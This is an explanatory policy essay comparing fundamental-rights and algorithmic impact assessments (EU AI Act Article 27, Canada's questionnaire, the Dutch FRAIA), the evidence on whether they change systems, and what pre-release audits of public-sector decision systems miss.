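*Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it may affect, the risks to each group, how people will oversee it, and how they will handle failures and complaints. They send the result to a regulator. The article doesn't require a false positive rate for each group, or set a rate above which an organisation must abandon the system.

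The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published nine days earlier postponed it to 2 December 2027, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. A benefit agency that launches a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without this assessment. Private organisations' existing systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

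The amendment also lets organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessments. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, accepts that this can avoid duplication but warns that some organisations may skip the wider assessment. Data protection reviews tend to concentrate on security, but a system can keep data secure and still wrongly stop people's payments.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act also doesn't cover many of the systems that shut people out. A supermarket that scans faces isn't normally a provider of public services, and a fixed formula like Robodebt's may not count as AI. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, wants regulators to define AI broadly because simple systems can discriminate too. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises the article's limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards".

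The Government of Canada requires federal departments to complete its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, when they start designing an automated decision system and again before they use it. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. The score places the system on one of four levels, and higher levels require stricter peer review and more human involvement. Departments must publish the results and update them when the system changes.

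A department that earns at least 80 percent of the points for safeguards can take 15 percent off its risk score. This deduction lowers a system with 90 risk points from 53 percent, which counts as high impact, to 45 percent, which counts as moderate. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. A department that hasn't found out whom its system might harm can therefore get a lower risk score than one that has.

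The Dutch assessment, which Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021, relies more on discussion. Lawyers, technical staff and others responsible for an algorithm meet to weigh its expected benefits against its effects on fundamental rights, then decide whether to use, change or drop it. Unlike Article 27, the assessment also covers algorithms that don't use AI.

In 2021, Sandbrook, Simlai and others proposed voluntary principles for conservation projects that use cameras, drones and other equipment that can record people. Under these principles, users should acknowledge that the equipment can affect people, use it only when necessary and proportionate, and evaluate all its possible effects on them. They should also seek consent, be open and accountable, respect people's rights and vulnerabilities, and protect the data. Sandbrook told RESET that he would never want to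 see all such cameras banned. At Corbett, the test of necessity would have ruled out flying drones at women gathering firewood, but a department that uses drones to frighten people is unlikely to adopt such a test voluntarily.

### Whether assessments change or stop systems

There is little evidence that these assessments prevent harm. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots of the Dutch assessment. Participants liked hearing from colleagues in other fields, and even the sceptics came away with a better opinion of the assessment. But the pilots were meant to encourage organisations to use it and to collect feedback, not to measure what happened to the algorithms. The organisers also relied on organisations that volunteered, and struggled to find enough. Some participants worried that staff would treat the questions as boxes to tick.

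*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines an American child-welfare tool that went through a four-year process, including an external ethical review and two evaluations. The reviewers considered the tool's accuracy and its effects on different racial groups, but not whether poverty should be used as a proxy for the risk that parents might mistreat a child. One case can't show how often reviews fail in this way.

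The same paper cites a study comparing the tool's recommendations with what staff did. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, but staff reduced the gap to 9 percent. An audit of the software alone would have missed this reduction. In other agencies, staff might widen a gap.

Researchers could use Canada's published assessments to study whether the questionnaire changes systems, but departments had published only 18 by 2024, five years after the requirement began, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. A better test would randomly assign similar projects to an early or late assessment, then compare how many projects agencies changed or cancelled in each group and how many legitimate people the rest shut out.

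Audits and trials that examined the system itself provide the clearest examples of a system being stopped. Auditors' findings led Rotterdam to pause its model, and a pilot led Amsterdam to end its own. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that measured results are harder to ignore than written answers about risk.

### What an audit before release can't find

Even a careful audit will miss groups that nobody thought to list. After release, someone independent of the operator should contact a random sample of the people the system has stopped and ask who they are and why they came. If a forgotten group accounts for 5 percent of wrongful blocks, a random sample of 60 wrongful blocks has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one person from that group.

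A system can also perform worse after its audit, as Britain's housing benefit model did after its pilot. The operator should therefore repeat the group and paired tests after every major change, and on a fixed schedule in case a change goes unnoticed. It should keep some tests hidden from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the model to pass them.

An accuracy test can't measure how harshly officials will treat the people a system selects, such as the Dutch parents who had to repay their whole childcare benefit. To find out, auditors have to follow a sample of cases to the end and record how long each person waited, what they lost, and whether they got it back. Officials should also need a new audit before attaching a heavier penalty to an existing check.

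People who never apply don't appear in a system's error rate. Suppose 10,000 people are entitled to a benefit, 8,000 apply, and a fraud check wrongly stops 400 of them, or 5 percent. The agency then improves the check but makes the form more intimidating. Now 7,000 apply, and the check wrongly stops 280, or 4 percent. The false positive rate has fallen, but the number of entitled people without the benefit has risen from 2,400 to 3,280. To notice this, the agency would have to compare the number of applicants with the number of people entitled, and preferably do the same for places that don't yet use the check. It would also have to ask people who didn't apply why they didn't.
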